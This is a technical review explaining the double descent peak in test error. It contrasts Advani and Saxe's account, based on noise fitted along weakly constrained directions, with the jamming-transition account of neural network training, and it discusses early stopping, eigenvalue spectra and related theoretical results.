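# Double descent as a jamming transition, and Advani and Saxe's account of high-dimensional learning dynamics

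## The peak in test error and the two explanations of it

In double descent, a machine-learning model's error on new data falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the model grows while its training data stays fixed. The peak occurs near the size at which the model can just fit all the training data. Physicists had seen this peak in simple learning machines by 1989, but the name "double descent" dates from 2018. Two groups explained the peak in neural networks. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, attributed it to the way gradient descent, the standard training method, fits noise. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2019), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, attributed it to a phase transition like the one that turns loose grains into a solid.

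### Training error, test error and the classical expectation

A neural network is a function with N adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a handwritten digit, and computes an output, such as a score that is positive for odd digits and negative for even ones. To train it, a practitioner collects P examples with known answers, called labels, and chooses a loss, which is a formula for how far the outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters in small steps. At each step, it computes which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, and moves them all slightly that way. The training error is the error on the P examples. The test error, which is the one that matters in use, is the error on new examples from the same source.

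The two can come apart. Take ten measurements that lie near a straight line, each a little off because of noise. A straight line has two parameters; it misses most of the points slightly and predicts new ones well. A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients and passes through every point exactly, but between and beyond the points it usually swings far from the line, because its coefficients have absorbed the noise. For squared error, statisticians split the expected test error into parts:

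expected test error = noise + bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Richer models have less bias and more variance, so their sum should trace a U as size grows, with the best model at the bottom. In 1992 Stuart Geman and colleagues measured both quantities and, as *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2018) recounts, claimed that the variance of neural networks rises with their width. In a standard textbook, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman warned that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". This theory gives no reason to expect test error to fall again once a model has more parameters than the data need, since each extra parameter seems to be another way to fit noise.

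This did not hold in practice. Advani and Saxe's example is VGG, an image-recognition network with 155 million parameters that predicts well after training on 1.2 million images from the ImageNet collection. VGG is weaker evidence than its parameter count suggests, because a network that sorts images into K classes produces K outputs per image and so has to match P × K numbers rather than P. In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) estimate that with ImageNet's million images and thousand classes, a network may need a billion parameters to fit everything. By that count, VGG is still in the classical, U-shaped regime. Clearer evidence has to come from smaller problems, where researchers can vary the model's size from below the point of exact fit to above it.

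### The double descent curve

Belkin and colleagues did this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their simplest model passes each image through a layer of fixed random weights and fits only the output weights. When many settings of the output weights fit the data equally well, the procedure picks the one with the smallest norm (overall size). With 10,000 training digits, test error first followed the classical U, then rose sharply as N approached 10,000, where the model lost all ability to classify. Past that point, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. The peak was at the interpolation threshold, the model size at which training error first reaches zero.

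A two-layer network with all its weights trained on 4,000 digits gave a similar curve. Its threshold lay near 40,000 parameters (the number of examples times the ten classes), or about fifty hidden units. Belkin and colleagues report the same shape for random forests, which average many decision trees. But they had to measure size by the number of leaves per tree up to the threshold and by the number of trees beyond it, so the forests are a less convincing case than the networks.

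These were small models. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the effect in architectures that practitioners were using, including convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers, provided they trained the models without early stopping or other regularization. According to OpenAI's summary, anything that moved the interpolation threshold, such as a different optimizer, more examples or more wrong labels, also moved the peak. Wrong labels made the peak much larger, and without them it was "smaller and easy to miss". Oddly, training on 4.5 times as many examples made test performance worse for transformers of intermediate size on a translation task with no added label noise. More data lowers the test error curve overall, but it also moves the threshold towards larger models, so a model that had been past the peak can end up on it.

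The degree-nine polynomial illustrates the intuition in OpenAI's summary. Exactly one such polynomial passes through ten given points, so if the points are noisy, there is no better-behaved alternative. A model at the threshold is similarly constrained. A larger model has many ways to fit the data, some of them good, and gradient descent tends to find a good one. The summary doesn't explain why. Belkin and colleagues suggest that a larger family of functions contains smoother ones that still fit the data, and that training favours those. Both ideas are plausible, but neither predicts how high the peak should be or exactly where it should occur in a deep network.

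### Two things called overfitting

People use "overfitting" for two different effects, and the peak in test error is hard to understand until they are separated. The first occurs while a single network trains. Its test error falls as gradient descent picks up the rule in the data, reaches a minimum, and often rises again as the network fits the noise. This late rise is called overtraining, and the usual remedy is early stopping, which means ending the training at the minimum. The second effect is overfitting by size, in which a larger network does worse on new data than a smaller one.

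Whether larger networks overfit can depend entirely on when training stops. Advani and Saxe ran a simulation in which a small "teacher" network of 30 hidden units generated 300 examples, with label noise as strong as the signal. They then trained "student" networks with between one and 16,326 hidden units, adjusting only the output weights. When they stopped training each student at its lowest test error, the largest student performed best. When they trained the students for very long, the best one had about 60 hidden units. Test error then peaked near 300 units and fell again in larger networks, but it stayed above that of the 60-unit network.

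Spigler and colleagues found the same link in deeper networks, with five hidden layers, trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They compared the test error at the end of training with its lowest value during training. The gap was small for small and large networks, and wide only near the threshold. Early stopping removed the peak altogether. The two groups therefore agree that the peak is largely due to overtraining in networks near the threshold.

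Early stopping also helps to explain why so many people had missed the peak. Practitioners normally stop training when the error on held-out data stops improving, which removes the peak before they can see it. But Nakkiran and colleagues later found that test error can also fall, rise and fall again during the training of a single network, so further training sometimes reverses the effect of overtraining.

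### Who saw the peak first

Belkin and colleagues called the pattern "previously unknown" and gave reasons others might have overlooked it. Classical statisticians mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features. Those who used richer models almost always regularized them, which flattens the peak. The peak is also narrow, so a coarse sweep over model sizes can miss it.

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), a letter to the journal that had published the paper, disputed the history. It cited a 1989 experiment in which Vallet and colleagues fitted a linear classifier by the pseudo-inverse, a formula that gives the least-squares solution with the smallest norm. They varied the number of examples rather than the size of the model, but the peak depends on the ratio of the two, the load α = P/N. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved, for very large N and in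 particular settings, that the pseudo-inverse solution improves as soon as α moves away from 1 in either direction. In 1998 Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin showed that adding purely random features can help a classifier at α = 1. In 2000 Duin plotted test error against the number of features on real data and obtained curves much like Belkin's.

In the same early work, the linear support vector machine showed no peak in test error. Neither did the closely related perceptron that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. (A perceptron is the simplest neural network, with no hidden layer.) The peak therefore depends on the loss and the fitting procedure as well as on the number of parameters and examples.

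These researchers had certainly found the peak in test error. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, go further and say that the analysis of perceptron learning as a phase transition had already identified the essential structure of double descent. But Spigler and colleagues note that a perceptron's test error eventually rises with N, whereas in their deep networks it kept falling slowly as far as they could follow it. Loog and colleagues themselves grant that Belkin's results with trained networks and forests go significantly beyond the linear case.

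Advani and Saxe posted their preprint in October 2017. They acknowledged that the error of the fully trained linear model had been known since the early 1990s. They added an analysis of how that error changes during training, as well as simulations of nonlinear networks. The first jamming paper, *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019), appeared as a preprint in September 2018 and dealt only with whether networks can fit their training data. Spigler and colleagues followed in October with a preprint on test error. In December 2018, Belkin and colleagues posted the paper that made "double descent" the common name. They cited both Advani and Saxe and Spigler and colleagues, and mentioned the connection to jamming, but *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, a post written for AI safety researchers, credits Belkin with the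 discovery.

Spigler and colleagues describe Advani and Saxe's paper as "a natural predecessor of our work". Haim Sompolinsky, who had co-written one of the 1992 statistical-physics papers that the first version drew on, joined as an author for the journal version, *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky, 2020). That version also adds a discussion of double descent under that name.

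### Jamming

Dry grains poured into a box flow because each one can move aside without pressing on its neighbours. As more grains are added, they reach a critical density at which no arrangement can keep them from touching and pressing on each other. The heap then becomes rigid, although its grains are as disordered as before. Physicists call this the jamming transition. They usually study it with simulated particles that repel each other only when they overlap, so the energy of the packing is zero below the critical density and positive above it. The energy grows smoothly from zero, but the number of contacts jumps from none to a number comparable with the number of coordinates needed to describe all the particles. The number of contacts also depends on the particles' shape, and ellipses can jam with fewer contacts per coordinate than spheres.

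Geiger and colleagues apply the physics of jamming to neural networks by treating the parameters as particle positions and the training loss as energy. An example that the network has not yet classified with a set margin corresponds to a pair of overlapping particles. Adding examples is like adding particles, and enlarging the network is like giving them more room.

### Where the accounts part

Advani and Saxe attribute the peak in test error near N = P to directions in parameter space that the training examples barely constrain. Long training produces large weights along these directions, and those weights encode noise. In much larger networks, the examples leave many directions entirely unconstrained. Gradient descent keeps the weights along those directions at their starting values and learns the remaining ones with less risk of fitting noise.

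In the jamming account, training means adjusting N parameters to satisfy P constraints. As N reaches a critical value N\*, the network abruptly goes from leaving many constraints unsatisfied to satisfying all of them. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, argue that the network's output grows without bound as N approaches N\* from above, which ruins its predictions. They also argue that the output of larger networks depends less on the parameters' random starting values.

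The two accounts disagree most plainly about where the peak is. Advani and Saxe put it at N = P, exactly in the linear model and roughly in their two-layer networks. Spigler and colleagues say that N\* is not P. With random labels they found that N\* grew in proportion to P, but with real digits it was much smaller and grew more slowly. Advani and colleagues (the 2020 version) describe the jamming result as a peak near the number of "effective" parameters, which would bring the two accounts closer together. This reconciliation is doubtful, because Spigler and colleagues measured the number of effective parameters in their own networks and found it was almost the same as N.

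The two accounts disagree less clearly about what diverges at the peak. In one the weights diverge, and in the other the output function does. Large weights and large outputs go together in a linear model, but not necessarily in a deep network.

The two accounts differ on why larger networks do better. One attributes it to directions that training never touches or learns safely, and the other to smaller random differences between one trained network and the next. Any explanation must also cover the cases where larger networks do not do better. Advani and colleagues found that after long training on very noisy labels, smaller networks did better, whether or not test error fell again past its peak.

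## Advani and Saxe: the peak as noise learned along poorly sampled directions

Advani and Saxe start from a model simple enough to solve exactly. A "teacher" multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, sums the results and adds random noise. Gradient descent then fits the N weights of a "student" of the same form by reducing its squared error on P of these inputs and their noisy outputs. The input numbers are random with variance 1/N, so each input vector has a length of about one. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is σ_w²/σ², where σ_w² is the variance of the teacher's weights and σ² is the variance of the noise. The student's test error has the double descent peak even though the student can only compute a weighted sum.

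### How the student learns each direction

The P training inputs are the columns of a matrix X. The N × N matrix XXᵀ, called the input correlation matrix, describes how the examples spread through the input space. Its eigenvectors are N perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue λ of a direction is the sum of the examples' squared components along it, so λ is large where the examples vary a lot and zero where no example has a component.

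Along these directions the student's weights stop affecting one another. Let z be the student's weight along one direction and z̄ the teacher's. For small steps, gradient descent follows

τ dz/dt = λ(z̄ − z) + √λ ε̃

where t is training time, τ depends on the learning rate, and ε̃ is the share of the label noise that falls on this direction, also with variance σ². The term λ(z̄ − z) pulls the student towards the teacher, while √λ ε̃ is a constant push from the noise. The two balance at z = z̄ + ε̃/√λ, and z approaches that value exponentially at the rate λ/τ.

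When λ is small, the pull weakens faster than the push. The student therefore learns a poorly sampled direction slowly, and what it ends up with is mostly noise: the squared error left in that weight averages σ²/λ. Averaging over all N directions gives the test error at any moment of training:

test error = σ² + average of [(σ_w² + σ₀²) e^(−2λt/τ) + (σ²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt/τ))²]

Here σ₀² is the variance of the student's initial weights. The shrinking exponential term is the part of the rule the student has not yet learned. The σ²/λ term is the noise the student has fitted, which grows from zero. The σ² in front is the noise in new labels, which no student can predict.

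### Why small eigenvalues crowd towards zero near N = P

The effect of the noise depends on how many eigenvalues are small. For large N and P, the non-zero eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which runs from (√α − 1)² to (√α + 1)², where α = P/N. The lower edge reaches zero only at α = 1. When α is below 1, a fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, and a gap separates them from the rest.

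A rough argument shows why. Suppose N = 300 and the examples arrive one at a time. After k examples, the part of the next input that lies outside the directions already covered has a squared length of about (N − k)/N. This is about two thirds for the 100th example but only 1/300 for the 300th. The student can fit the 300th label only by moving its weights in the direction of that small new part, so even a small error in the label produces a very large weight. With 200 examples, the new part never gets that small. With 600, many examples have some component along every direction, and their noise averages out.

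Take SNR = 5, zero initial weights and unlimited training, and measure error in units of σ_w². The formula then reduces to

- (1 − α) + 0.2/(1 − α) for α below 1
- 0.2α/(α − 1) for α above 1

The last column of the table gives the error under the best L2 regularization, which adds to the loss a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

| α = P/N | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue | Test error, unlimited training | Test error, best L2 penalty |
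|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 2.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.000025 | 20 | 0.56 |
| 1.1 | 0.0024 | 2.2 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

A student that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.2, so between α = 0.8 and α = 1.2 unlimited training is worse than no training. With the best penalty there is no peak. In Advani and Saxe's simulations with N = 300, at α = 0.5, 1 and 2, both training and test error followed the predicted curves throughout training.

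The linear model explains the peak better than it explains the success of large models. As N grows past the peak, the error falls to about 0.89 near α = 0.55 and then rises back towards 1.2, staying well above the small model's error of 0.4 at α = 2. But this is not a fair test of model size, because N is also the number of inputs here. Raising it changes the task, since the student has to recover more teacher weights from the same P examples.

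### What protects large models, and what it costs

Two things limit the fitted noise when N is much larger than P. The first is the frozen subspace, the directions with λ = 0, along which gradient descent never moves the weights. Every individual weight ordinarily still changes during training, so the frozen directions are visible only after rotation to the eigenvectors. The second is the gap between zero and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, which widens as N grows. At α = 0.1 that eigenvalue is 0.47, so no non-zero eigenvalue is small enough to greatly amplify the noise.

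The student learns no noise in the frozen subspace, but it also learns none of the rule there, which is why (1 − α) appears in the worked example. It also keeps its initial weights in that subspace. If these are as large as the teacher's, the error at α = 0.5 rises from 0.9 to 1.4, which is worse than predicting zero. Above α = 1, long training erases the initial weights, so keeping them small matters most in large models.

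Advani and Saxe extend the analysis to deep linear networks, whose layers multiply together into a single weighted sum. They find that with small initial weights, the directions share one speed factor and the frozen ones stay frozen. This creates a conflict in deep networks, because small initial weights also make early training very slow.

The same equations explain why large networks fit random labels almost as quickly as real ones, which had puzzled people. When α is below 1, the time needed to reach a given small training error grows only with the logarithm of the noise variance. Fitting noise therefore takes little extra time, and the speed of fitting is a poor guide to how well the network will predict.

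### Early stopping

Since the noisiest directions are also the slowest to learn, stopping early leaves most of their noise unlearned. For a single direction whose weight starts at zero, the best time to stop is t = (τ/λ) log(1 + SNR × λ). This time is later for cleaner data, but it grows only logarithmically with the SNR.

Early stopping uses the same stopping time for every direction. At SNR = 5 and α = 1, the ideal times run from about 0.8τ for the largest eigenvalue to 5τ for the smallest, so a compromise adds little error. Advani and Saxe found that at this SNR, with small initial weights, early stopping came within 3% of the error under the best L2 penalty, with the largest shortfall around α = 1. No algorithm can beat the best L2 penalty when the inputs, weights and noise are all Gaussian, so this is a demanding comparison. At SNR = 100, the ideal times would run from 1.5τ to 100τ,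 and a single stopping time would fit them less well.

### Networks with a hidden layer

The simulations with a 30-unit teacher and 300 examples keep the task fixed while the student grows. The teacher has 15 inputs and ReLU hidden units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each result is an average over 50 random seeds. When the student's first layer stays at its random starting values, training the output weights is the linear problem again, with hidden-unit activities as the inputs. N is then the number of hidden units, so the peak came near 300 hidden units.

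Advani and Saxe also checked the mechanism by computing the eigenvalues of the hidden-layer activity for 1,000 examples. With 500 hidden units there was a gap above zero. With 1,000 the gap closed, and with 2,000 half the eigenvalues were zero and a gap separated them from the rest. These results support the mechanism more strongly than the position of the peak alone, since other explanations could also put a peak at N = P.

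When both layers train, each hidden unit has 16 weights (15 incoming and one outgoing), so N = P at about 19 hidden units, close to where the peak appeared. The test error at the peak levelled off at a high value, whereas it kept growing when the first layer was fixed. In this small network, the linear theory seems to predict the peak's location correctly but not its height.

Which size does best depends on the noise as well as on when training stops:

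- At SNR = 1, the case described earlier, the largest student won only with early stopping. It had about 544 times as many hidden units as the teacher (both versions of the paper print 344). After very long training, the best student was even smaller when both layers trained, with about five hidden units instead of 60.
- At SNR = 10, the largest student with a fixed first layer was best even without early stopping.
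- At SNR = 0.01, every student with more than 300 hidden units fitted the nearly random labels perfectly and predicted badly.

So the largest network could memorize pure noise, and with the same capacity to memorize, it could also predict very well from clean data.

Larger students can also do worse for reasons unrelated to overtraining. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* analyses training in which only the first layer learns and every step uses a fresh example, which rules out overtraining. The final test error still increases with the student's size.

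### A peak without label noise

If the peak is fitted noise, clean labels ought to remove it. In the 2020 version Advani and Saxe show why they need not. For a student with a fixed first layer, they split the test error after long training into three parts:

- approximation error, which remains even with the best possible output weights
- null-space error, from directions the training examples do not reach
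- overfitting error, from having only P examples

Advani and Saxe tested this on 50 noiseless examples from a 20-unit teacher. The overfitting error still peaked where the number of hidden units equalled the number of examples. The part of the teacher that the student cannot represent acts as noise, and the student fits it. Widening the network reduces this effective noise until N reaches P, after which the noise levels off. Further improvement comes from the growing gap in the eigenvalues.

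This also explains why the better network size depends on SNR. With clean labels, a wider network does better because it can represent more of the rule. With very noisy labels, that advantage hardly matters, and after long training the wider network has more overfitting error than the narrower one.

The test on real data is weaker. Advani and Saxe trained networks to tell 7s from 9s using 1,024 MNIST images, and again the largest networks did best. The peak was less distinct, which they attribute to limited computing. They trained for 5,000 passes through the data, against at least 75,000 in the other simulations, and stopped at 1,740 hidden units. The experiment can also hardly locate the peak, because each image has 784 pixels. When both layers train, each hidden unit therefore has 785 weights, and the number of parameters N passes the number of examples P between one and two hidden units.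 In the 2020 version, Advani and Saxe instead place the peak where the number of "effective" parameters matches the number of examples, but they don't give that number for these networks.

Pixels in an image are also strongly correlated, while the Marchenko–Pastur curve assumes independent inputs. The equation for each direction still holds when inputs are correlated, but the eigenvalues can have a quite different distribution. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, found that another peak, besides the one at N = P, can appear when N grows as the square of P.

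### A complexity bound that falls with width

Learning theorists often measure a model's capacity by its Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the model can match random ±1 labels on average. A low value guarantees that training and test error are close. For a network with H hidden ReLU units, a standard bound is

complexity ≤ B₁B₂C √(H/P)

where B₁ limits the incoming weights of each hidden unit, B₂ the size of the output weights and C the size of the inputs. With fixed limits on the weights this bound grows with width, whereas in the simulations overtraining shrank beyond H = P.

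Advani and Saxe replace the fixed limit B₂ with the largest output weights that gradient descent can reach from zero. For a fixed first layer this gives

complexity ≤ B₁C × (s/λ_min) × √(min(P, H)/P)

where λ_min is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the hidden-layer activity and s is the strongest alignment between the labels and any one of its directions. Once H exceeds P the square root stays at 1, because the extra directions are frozen. Meanwhile λ_min keeps growing, so the bound can fall. It has the right shape, but it is an upper limit and does not predict the test error itself.

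### When both layers learn

The exact results above all rely on fixed features, so training changes only how the student weights its inputs or hidden units. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analyse networks in which both layers learn. The labels depend on a single direction in the input space, plus noise. They let the width m grow while keeping the number of examples per parameter fixed, at 0.3 in their main example. Their equations come from statistical physics and replace the network's errors with Gaussian approximations, but the resulting curves agree well with simulations of real two-layer networks.

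If the output weights start small, the network learns the relevant direction in a time that does not depend on m, and training and test error fall together. Overfitting begins only after a time proportional to m. The output weights then grow to the order of √m, the training error goes to zero and the test error rises. The first-layer weights also lose most of their alignment with the relevant direction, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning". If the output weights start large, the network skips much of the feature learning and predicts worse.

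This supports the advice to start small and stop early, but the reason for the delay is different. The linear student learns noise late because some eigenvalues are tiny, and in very large models those eigenvalues disappear. Montanari and Urbani's networks learn it late because the output weights need time to grow, and wider networks need longer. Long training also does considerable damage at 0.3 examples per parameter, well away from N = P. A network with a fixed first layer could not show feature unlearning. The proportionality to m comes from the approximate equations. Montanari and Urbani rigorously prove a weaker result, that the gap between training and test error stays small for times well below m^(1/4).

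### When early stopping stops helping

Early stopping may not always be needed, even with many wrong labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, studied kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between a new input and each training example. Their labels follow a linear rule, except for a fraction ε whose values are set by coin flip. In high dimensions, the kernel matters only through the strength μ₁ of its linear part, which learns the rule, and the strength μ⋆ of its higher-order part, which lets it fit individual exceptions.

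Each eigenvalue s of the input correlations becomes μ₁²s + μ⋆² in the kernel. The added constant keeps every eigenvalue away from zero, so it acts on new predictions much like a built-in L2 penalty. The model still fits every wrong label, but it does so through corrections that barely affect its predictions elsewhere. Early stopping helps exactly when

μ₁/μ⋆ > [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

The threshold is about 1.03 with 10% random labels and 0.43 with 50%, so more noise makes early stopping useful for more kernels. The number of examples affects how much early stopping helps, but not the threshold. Advani and Saxe's linear student corresponds to the limit where μ⋆ goes to zero, where early stopping always helps. A kernel exactly at the threshold, trained to the end, has the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time.

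Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also trained networks on 2,800 images of cats, 2,800 of dogs and 1,400 of cars, with random labels on the cars. Shallow networks and networks with fixed features got worse at telling cats from dogs as they fitted the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional and residual networks barely got worse, and their best test performance came after they had fitted every car's random label. The result held with other training procedures, and when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead.

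For such networks, overtraining is a much smaller problem than the linear theory would suggest for data with 20% random labels. But the squared loss was still above zero when training ended after 1,500 passes through the data, so a slow deterioration like the one in Montanari and Urbani's equations could appear with longer training. The kernel theory shows that fitting noise can be harmless, but how deep networks learn features that allow this is still unknown.

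## The jamming account: a sharp limit on what a network can fit

Geiger and colleagues asked only when training can bring a deep network's loss to zero. Nobody can solve deep networks exactly, unlike the model Advani and Saxe started from. The method comes from the physics of packed particles, where physicists can learn a good deal about a packing by counting contacts, without calculating each particle's position.

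### From particles to networks

The networks sort inputs into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, by the sign of their output f. Each training example has a shortfall Δ = ε − yf, where ε is the margin the network has to reach. Examples with positive Δ are unsatisfied, and their number is N_Δ. The quadratic hinge loss is

loss = (1/P) × sum of ½Δ² over the unsatisfied examples

Apart from the factor 1/P, this is the energy of a packing of soft spheres, in which each overlapping pair contributes half the square of its overlap. The rest of the dictionary follows:

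| Packed particles | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Positions of the particles | Parameters |
| A pair of particles | A training example |
| Overlap of a pair | Shortfall Δ of an unsatisfied example |
| Gap between a pair | Amount by which an example exceeds its margin |
| Energy | Quadratic hinge loss |
| Density | Load, P/N |

An unsatisfied example is not necessarily misclassified. It may lie on the correct side, but too close to the boundary.

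The hinge loss makes the transition sharp because it reaches exactly zero once every example is classified with the required margin, and gradient descent then stops. The more common cross-entropy loss, log(1 + e^(−yf)), is always positive, like a force that particles exert at any distance. Even well-classified examples keep changing the weights, which grow without limit. In practice someone has to stop the training, and where the transition appears depends on when they do. Switching to the hinge loss made little difference to accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Geiger and colleagues retrained a strong existing network and got errors of 3.61% to 3.82% with the hinge loss, against 3.72% with cross-entropy.

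### The counting argument

Suppose N is just below N\*, so training gets stuck at a small positive loss. Two simple arguments bound how many examples can be unsatisfied.

Counting equations gives an upper limit on N_Δ, the number of unsatisfied examples. As N approaches N\*, the loss goes to zero, and so does the shortfall Δ of every unsatisfied example. Each of these examples contributes one equation, Δ = 0, in the N parameters. Independent equations generally have a common solution only if there are no more equations than unknowns, so N_Δ ≤ N.

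The lower limit comes from stability. A network with a smooth output can be stuck only where the loss curves downward in no direction. Up to the factor 1/P, the Hessian has two parts:

- H₀ = sum of ∇Δ∇Δᵀ
- H_p = sum of Δ × (second derivatives of Δ)

Both sums run over the unsatisfied examples. Each example gives H₀ upward curvature along one direction, the one in which its shortfall changes fastest, so H₀ is flat in at least N − N_Δ directions. H_p is small near the transition because the shortfalls are small, but it can curve downward. If its number of negative eigenvalues, N₋, exceeds N_Δ, H₀ has too few upward-curving directions to offset all the downward ones in H_p. Some direction is then flat in H₀ and downward in H_p, and gradient descent escapes along it. A stuck network must therefore have N_Δ ≥ N₋.

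Now write N₋ = C₀N. Since N_Δ cannot exceed P, a network can be stuck only if C₀N ≤ P, and so

N\* ≤ P/C₀

With more parameters than this, there are too few examples to keep the network's loss above zero. That would explain why large networks rarely end up in poor minima, even though their loss surfaces are far from convex.

For ReLU networks with random labels, Geiger and colleagues argue that C₀ = 1/2. Flipping the signs of all labels and of the last layer's weights leaves the loss unchanged but reverses the curvature of the network's output, so upward and downward curvature should be equally common. The argument is not rigorous, but the eigenvalues they measured were symmetric for both digits and random data. A ReLU also has a kink at zero, where a network can come to rest whatever the second derivatives are, as a ball rests at the bottom of a V. Kinks held the network in place along 21%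 to 25% of the N directions. That leaves about N/4 directions for the unsatisfied examples to stabilise, so N_Δ ≥ N/4 and N\* ≤ 4P. Networks with the smooth tanh activation have no kinks, and their measured C₀ was 0.43, so the bound is about 2.3P.

This result holds if the constraints are independent and no identical inputs have different labels. It also requires C₀ to stay above zero as networks grow, which Spigler and colleagues only conjecture in general.

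The most important condition is that nearly all parameters affect the output. In the networks studied, only one parameter per hidden unit was redundant, because scaling up a ReLU's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. But a badly initialized network can give the same output for every input. It then effectively has one parameter, and training can get stuck however large the network is.

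### The test with random labels

To find N\*, Geiger and colleagues placed P points at random on a sphere, gave them random labels, and narrowed a network until it could no longer be trained to classify them all correctly. N\* was proportional to P only when they trained the network for long enough. After short training, the network always misclassified some points in large datasets, so they found no transition.

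They then looked for a jump in N_Δ, the number of unsatisfied examples. They trained networks with about 8,000 parameters and two, three or five hidden layers for ten million steps on different numbers of examples. Up to P/N = 2.8, the networks satisfied every example. Above 2.9, N_Δ/N was about 0.75. A network of this size can therefore fit about 22,800 random labels, and just past that point about 6,000 examples are unsatisfied. Few of these are misclassified at first, because the number of misclassified examples rises smoothly from zero.

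In between, training had not settled even after ten million steps. But intermediate outcomes were rare. In 128 runs that Spigler and colleagues made close to the transition, using networks with three hidden layers, 37 ended with no unsatisfied examples and 74 ended with more than 0.4N unsatisfied examples. They attribute most of the other 17 to rounding errors and a few to stopping training too soon.

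The jump is stronger evidence for the theory than the bound is. The bound correctly implies that N\* grows no faster than P, but it is a poor estimate of N\*. It guarantees only that 8,000 parameters can fit 2,000 examples, about an eleventh of the number they did fit. The linear theory gives no reason to expect the jump, in which thousands of examples become unsatisfied together.

Depth made no visible difference to how many random labels a network could fit at a given N. This is compatible with theorems showing that deep networks can express some functions with far fewer parameters than shallow ones, because those theorems concern specially structured functions and random labels have no structure. The finding covers only fully connected networks, and Geiger and colleagues suggest that depth may help in convolutional ones.

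N\* is a limit on what training achieves, which may be less than what the network could represent. It shifts slightly with the optimizer, batch size and learning rate, so networks just below N\* are probably in local minima while better solutions exist elsewhere. Training does fall short in this way in simpler models. In *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2025) studied a perceptron with a negative margin, which tolerates small errors, and very wide two-layer networks in which each hidden unit receives a separate part of the input. They calculated the exact load beyond which no weights can satisfy all the examples, and found that gradient descent failed before reaching it.

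### Digits, and the peak in test error

Real data are easier to fit. For the odd-or-even task on MNIST, Geiger and colleagues reduced each image to its ten principal components, the combinations of pixels that vary most across the collection, because otherwise most of the parameters would have been in the first layer. N_Δ/N jumped again, to about 0.5. The network had 3,900 parameters and the number of images ranged from 31,000 to 68,000, so the jump came between 8 and 17 examples per parameter, compared with fewer than 3 for random labels.

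N\* grows more slowly for digits than for random labels, probably because a network that has learned to recognize digits already fits most new ones, whereas every new random label is an extra constraint. The measurements don't show whether N\* eventually stops growing. No one had a formula for N\* on real data, so the jamming account could not predict where test error would peak without first training the networks.

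The jamming account predicted that the peak in test error would move with N\*. Spigler and colleagues tested this by varying the width of their five-hidden-layer networks from 1 to 3,000 units and training them on 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 digits. The three test-error curves peaked at different network sizes. When they divided each N by the N\* for that dataset, the peaks lined up at 1, each a sharp cusp. Networks with two hidden layers behaved similarly. These results link the peak to the limit of what a network can fit, but only on one easy task with ten inputs.

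### Is the peak at N = P?

Much of the disagreement with Advani and Saxe comes from the loss. They used squared error, which requires the output to equal each label. P examples then give P equations, which N parameters can generally solve only if N ≥ P. The hinge loss requires only that each output clear a margin, and examples that clear it easily don't constrain the parameters. Even a perceptron with N parameters can separate about 2N randomly labelled points. N\* can therefore be well below P even without structure in the data, and it was about 0.35P for random labels.

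In Advani and Saxe's linear model, the number of inputs equals the number of parameters, so the model cannot show which of the two sets the position of the peak. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020) separated them in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*. They used squared error on models with a fixed random first layer and on fully trained networks with 196 inputs. When the labels were very noisy, two peaks appeared as they added examples, one where P equalled the number of inputs and one at P = N. They called this triple descent.

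The peak at P = number of inputs comes only from label noise and forms early in training. The peak at P = N also comes from the random starting weights, so it can occur with clean labels. It forms late because it depends on very small eigenvalues, as in Advani and Saxe's analysis. Penalizing large weights, or averaging the outputs of ten networks, shrank the peak at P = N but hardly affected the other.

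The activation function decides which peak is larger. Its non-linear part acts like independent noise added to the features, which keeps the eigenvalues away from zero when P equals the number of inputs. With a purely linear activation only the peak at the number of inputs remains, and with the absolute value only the one at P = N. (The additional peak that Adlam and Pennington found has another origin: the two layers of weights supply sets of features of very different sizes.)

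The results on real images are the most useful for settling the dispute over location. With a fixed first layer, the second peak stayed at P = N on MNIST. When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained whole networks on CIFAR-10, the peak moved to more examples than parameters, and moved further as training went on. This agrees with Spigler and colleagues, and suggests that the peak falls exactly at P = N only in models with fixed features. How the shift grows with network size is less clear. d'Ascoli and colleagues report that the number of examples at the peak grows more slowly than N, but their explanation, that each new image is easier to fit than the last, implies that it should grow faster.

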